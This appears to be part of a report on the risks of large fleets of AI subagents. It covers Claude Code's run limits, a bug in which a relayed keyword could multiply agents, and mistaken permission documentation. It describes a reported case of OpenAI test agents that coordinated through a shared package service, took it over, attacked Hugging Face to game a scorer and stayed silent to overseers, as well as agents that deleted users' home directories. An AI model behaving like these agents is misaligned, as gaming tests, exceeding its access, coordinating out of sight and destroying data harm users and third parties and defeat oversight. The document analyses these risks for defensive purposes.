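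The research systems also define their own grants, which an ordinary code host would not recognize. An operator would need to put a gateway between the subagents and the host to check each grant and forward the permitted calls. If the gateway holds one credential for all 1,000 repositories, an attacker who compromises it can reach them all, no matter how narrow each subagent's permissions are.

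## Default settings and incidents in deployed systems

An operator who has not built such a gateway depends on the agent product's default settings. Unless someone changes them, those settings determine how many subagents a job can start and what each one may do.

### The caps in Claude Code

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code workflows, as of October 2026, lists several limits on the size of a run:

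| Limit | Default | Stated purpose or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents running at once | 16, or fewer on a computer with few processors | Limits the load on the user's computer |
| Subagents in one run | 1,000 | Prevents runaway loops and bounds their cost |
| Items in one list that a script hands out | 4,096 | A longer list causes an error, because silently cutting it would drop part of the work |
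| Number of subagents Claude aims for | Fewer than 10, or fewer than 5 on the Pro plan | Advice to the model, which a user's request can override |
| Warning about a large run | More than 25 subagents, or a projected 1.5 million text tokens | Tells the user where to stop the run, but does not pause it |

The caps are meant to protect the user's computer and budget, not to prevent attacks or unauthorized actions. The cap of 1,000 also limits the number of subagents in a single run, but at the hypothetical failure rate of 0.1% per subagent, a run of that size still has a 63% chance of at least one compromised subagent.

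Users can set the number of subagents that run at once from 1 to 256. A higher setting gives a person less time to intervene, although the fleet reads the same number of pages in total. If each of 1,000 jobs takes ten minutes, the run lasts about ten and a half hours with 16 subagents at a time and about 40 minutes with 256.

The ultracode setting makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, and a single request can lead to several workflows in a row. While it is on, Claude Code doesn't warn about large runs or enforce its usual limit on simultaneous subagents outside workflows, and in auto mode it doesn't ask the user to approve the first workflow. Anthropic reasons that a user who turns on ultracode has already agreed to large runs. These checks are therefore missing in the sessions most likely to have many subagents, though the cap of 1,000 subagents per run still applies.

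Users can also start a single workflow by typing the word "ultracode" in a request. Before version 2.1.210, the word had the same effect when another system relayed it into the session as part of a comment on a proposed code change, so an outsider's comment could have turned one agent into many. Claude Code now ignores the keyword in relayed text.

### What happens when a run reaches its usage limit

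According to Anthropic, each subagent's requests to the model count toward the same usage limits as the user's main conversation, and a workflow counts toward the plan's rate limits. These limits restrict the subagents' combined use of the model, but they do not count deletions, payments or changes to repositories.

If a run exhausts a subscriber's allowance during an interactive session, the affected subagents can wait for the allowance to reset. In an unattended run, they fail. A failed subagent can leave an empty entry in the script's results, and the example script in Anthropic's documentation discards empty entries. A security audit written that way could skip 200 of 1,000 files and still look complete. In Claude Code's built-in research workflow, by contrast, the final report lists a claim as unverified if a rate limit prevents the workflow's reviewers from checking it.

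Restarts can make a fleet of subagents take more actions than its size suggests. When a subagent produces no output for too long, Claude Code restarts it from the same instructions, up to five times. The new attempt has no record of what the previous one did, although any files the previous one changed stay changed. If the previous attempt had already sent an email, the new one might send it again.

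Relaunching a stopped workflow can repeat many jobs that had already finished. Claude Code reuses saved results only up to the first subagent that failed, then reruns that subagent and every one that started after it. If the second of 1,000 subagents failed, the relaunch would repeat the 998 jobs after it, even if all of them had finished. Each rerun exposes the subagent again to whatever it reads, so an operator who estimates risk only from the number of subagents may undercount exposures.

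### Documented and actual permissions

Claude Code runs most subagents in the background, where they have fewer built-in tools than the main session. According to Anthropic, they still have the command line, file editing, web access and every tool the user has connected through MCP. A user can give a subagent its own copy of a repository, and Claude Code then blocks commands that would run in the original. This prevents subagents from overwriting one another's work, but a credential available on the command line still works from the copy.

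In June 2026, the security company PromptArmor found an error in documentation that operators could use to work out what subagents can do. Its report, *Claude Dynamic Workflows use Incorrect Permissions*, quotes the documentation as promising that workflow subagents would always run in a restricted mode, whatever mode the user's session was in. This mode allows limited file editing without approval. In version 2.1.168, the subagents instead took on the session's mode. If the user had turned off approval prompts, the subagents could run shell commands, send data over the network and edit protected files without asking.

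PromptArmor published the finding as Anthropic was about to turn workflows on by default for all users on June 8. By October, Anthropic's documentation described subagents as inheriting the session's mode in such cases. A company that had relied on the earlier promise would have underestimated what every subagent in a run could do. It could have found the error by having one subagent attempt a harmless action that should have required approval.

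Codex subagents, like Claude Code's, inherit the user's choices for the session, so a single decision to remove restrictions can affect every subagent in that session. OpenAI recommends a mode called auto-review, which is much like Claude Code's auto mode. A second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user.

OpenAI's safety documentation for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, also describes training the model to avoid destroying data and advises users to let the agent contact only trusted websites. Training can reduce how often an agent attempts a destructive action, and a sandbox limits what happens when it does. A user who gives Codex full access still benefits from the training but is no longer protected by the sandbox.

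### A shared credential at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had its own task from ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. The incident is relevant to fleets with identical permissions because the agents ran in parallel under one operator and had the same access to a shared service, although they were not subagents of one orchestrator.

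The service was Artifactory, a repository from which the agents could install software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many research workloads shared an Artifactory credential by design. OpenAI had provided it for installing packages, but it also let agents save files that others could read, so they could exchange messages without exploiting any flaw. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file it needed. Others found such notes and began leaving their own, and the agents gradually came to use Artifactory as a message board.

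By late June, some agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Late on July 4, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. The outage led to a second investigation, which found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over July 5 and 6, it removed the shared credential from new research workloads and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do.

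Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's offices, says this was possible because agents could post messages with only the permissions they needed to install packages, and Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Giving each agent its own credential would have made it easier to see which agent posted each message, but it would not have stopped agents from leaving messages this way.

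The agents then left their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

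OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, the attackers made up 0.8% to 3.5% of all agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

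The tests did not include the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, so these shares are not estimates of the risk for an ordinary Codex user. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the production version of Codex, with its usual instructions, could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of its level in the test setup. OpenAI also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined.

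### Why joint action breaks the independence assumption

METR examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them (at least 480) joined it. If each agent had decided independently of the others, the expected number of attackers would have been about 19, even at the highest overall rate of 3.5%.

Part of this difference comes from the kinds of agents that found the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests, and some appear to be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task was more likely to look for a way to cheat, whether or not it could communicate with others. The impossible tasks were thus a common cause of failure across agents, like the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's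 model.

The timing shows that the agents also influenced one another. Participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes the recorded reasoning of an agent that recognized the attack was outside its assignment but continued, citing its impossible task and "peers doing it."

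One agent became a coordinator, although nobody had appointed it. It sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents divided those assignments further. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The network therefore became partly hierarchical, and an agent following another agent's directions could affect Hugging Face without having planned an attack.

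Agents that share discoveries can complete attacks that one agent alone would almost never complete. Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. If N agents share what they find, the discoveries can come from different agents, and the chance that the group makes all three is (1 − 0.99^N)³.

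| Fleet size N | Chance that at least one agent makes all three discoveries alone | Chance that the fleet makes all three between them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.99% |

With these invented numbers, going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the chance of success by 10 if the agents don't share discoveries, and by almost 300 if they do. The example assumes that agents make discoveries independently and that every discovery is useful to the others. It still shows why a test of one isolated agent can greatly underestimate what a communicating fleet can do.

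METR believes the agents on the board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even over a very long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments meant to give the others information. A model that assumes each agent pursues only its own score would leave out this behavior. But METR warns that the difficulty of the milestones is hard to judge. Coordination sometimes broke down, and the agents never found a general way to trick the scorer in the period METR studied.

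METR's figures have limited precision. The researchers had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading, though it found no specific case.

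Operators also can't assume that at least one agent in a large fleet will report a problem. According to Axios, only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of no reports would have been about one in 170,000. Either the individual chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents' decisions to stay silent were strongly correlated.

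### A subagent with access to a whole home directory

On July 10, 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory. According to his account, summarized in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was running Codex in Ultra, a highly autonomous mode. During a cleanup task, a subagent assigned to review work reportedly mistook the home directory for something it should delete. Shumer stopped the process after it had deleted much of his data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that he acknowledged using full-access mode.

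One subagent caused this loss with one command. As with the shared database in the earlier calculations, additional subagents with the same access would have made such a mistake more likely but could hardly have destroyed more. A review subagent has little need to delete files outside the project, so a narrower permission could have prevented the loss without stopping the review.

Another developer, Joey Kudish, described a similar deletion. Ticong reports that the model had already finished his task correctly when it started a cleanup he had not requested. It gave a subagent a wrong or incomplete file path, and the subagent began deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered them from backups. The parent agent seems to have made the original mistake, and the subagent acted on it.

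Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions, most of which happened in full-access mode without a sandbox or auto-review (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to change the home directory setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. OpenAI planned to direct more users toward safer permission settings and add further safeguards, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*.

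Models from more than one company have made this kind of mistake. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation to a user after Claude Code deleted most of the files on the user's Mac. The command was supposed to remove three project folders, but the agent had added the home directory to the end of it. The two cases had different immediate causes, but both agents had permission to delete far more than their tasks required.

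Ticong describes a case from OpenAI's own testing in which a user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking. A limit of three deletions would not have prevented this, but permission to delete only the named machines would have.

### Separate tokens in one place

An earlier theft shows that many narrow permissions can fail together. Businesses that used Drift, a sales chatbot from Salesloft, had each authorized it to connect to their accounts at Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift held a token for each account. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from many of these accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations.

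This arrangement resembled per-agent scoping in one respect, because a token for one company's account did not open another's. But the same integration held all the companies' tokens, so the attackers did not need to break into each company, and hundreds of losses were likely to occur together. If 700 companies had instead each faced an independent 0.1% chance of such a theft, the chance of two or more companies being affected would have been only about 16%.

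The attackers also searched the stolen records for passwords and access keys to other systems, which could have given them access beyond Salesforce. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, which stopped further access but could not recover the copied data. Okta, an identity-management company, said that the attackers had tried to use a token for its account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses, a restriction that applied even if the token was stolen from Drift.

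This theft is relevant because an orchestrator or gateway that stores a whole fleet's tokens is in the same position as Drift, however narrow each token's permissions are. People carried out the theft, so it provides no evidence about how often AI agents fail.

### Missing runs and selected cases

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from OpenAI's "handful of reports" about deleted files without knowing how many jobs ran without incident. If there were five reports from a million comparable jobs, the rate would be one in 200,000, and a fleet of 1,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one such deletion, assuming independence. If the five reports came from only 10,000 jobs, the chance would be about 39%. Some users who lost files may also not have reported it.

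Publicity also affects which cases become known. The AI Incident Database normally adds an entry only after someone has reported the incident elsewhere. Shumer's post about his files drew 4.5 million views, according to one of the articles the database lists. A less prominent user might have lost as much without any article appearing. Deletions are also easy to notice, while a user may never find out that a subagent sent a password to an attacker.

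Misbehavior by large fleets may be easier to detect because it causes more disruption. At OpenAI, the June alert did not lead anyone to stop the tests. The July 4 outage prompted the investigation that uncovered the agents' control of Artifactory. A dozen agents might have used the service in the same way without overloading it. Known incidents could therefore overrepresent large fleets, even if small ones misbehave just as often.

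The Hugging Face investigation is unusual in giving an approximate number of agents, but it lacks a comparison, because OpenAI did not run the same test with 100 agents or with tens of thousands that could not communicate. METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the board. They can show how those agents behaved once they found one another, but not how the number of agents affects the chance that such a group forms.

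Companies that operate agent products could supply much of the missing information. For each run, they could record the number of subagents, the permission mode, the number of attempts and whether any subagent took an unauthorized action. If they published the totals, including runs without incidents, researchers could compare fleets of different sizes under the same permissions. Researchers would still need to account for the type of work, since users may give large and small fleets different jobs.
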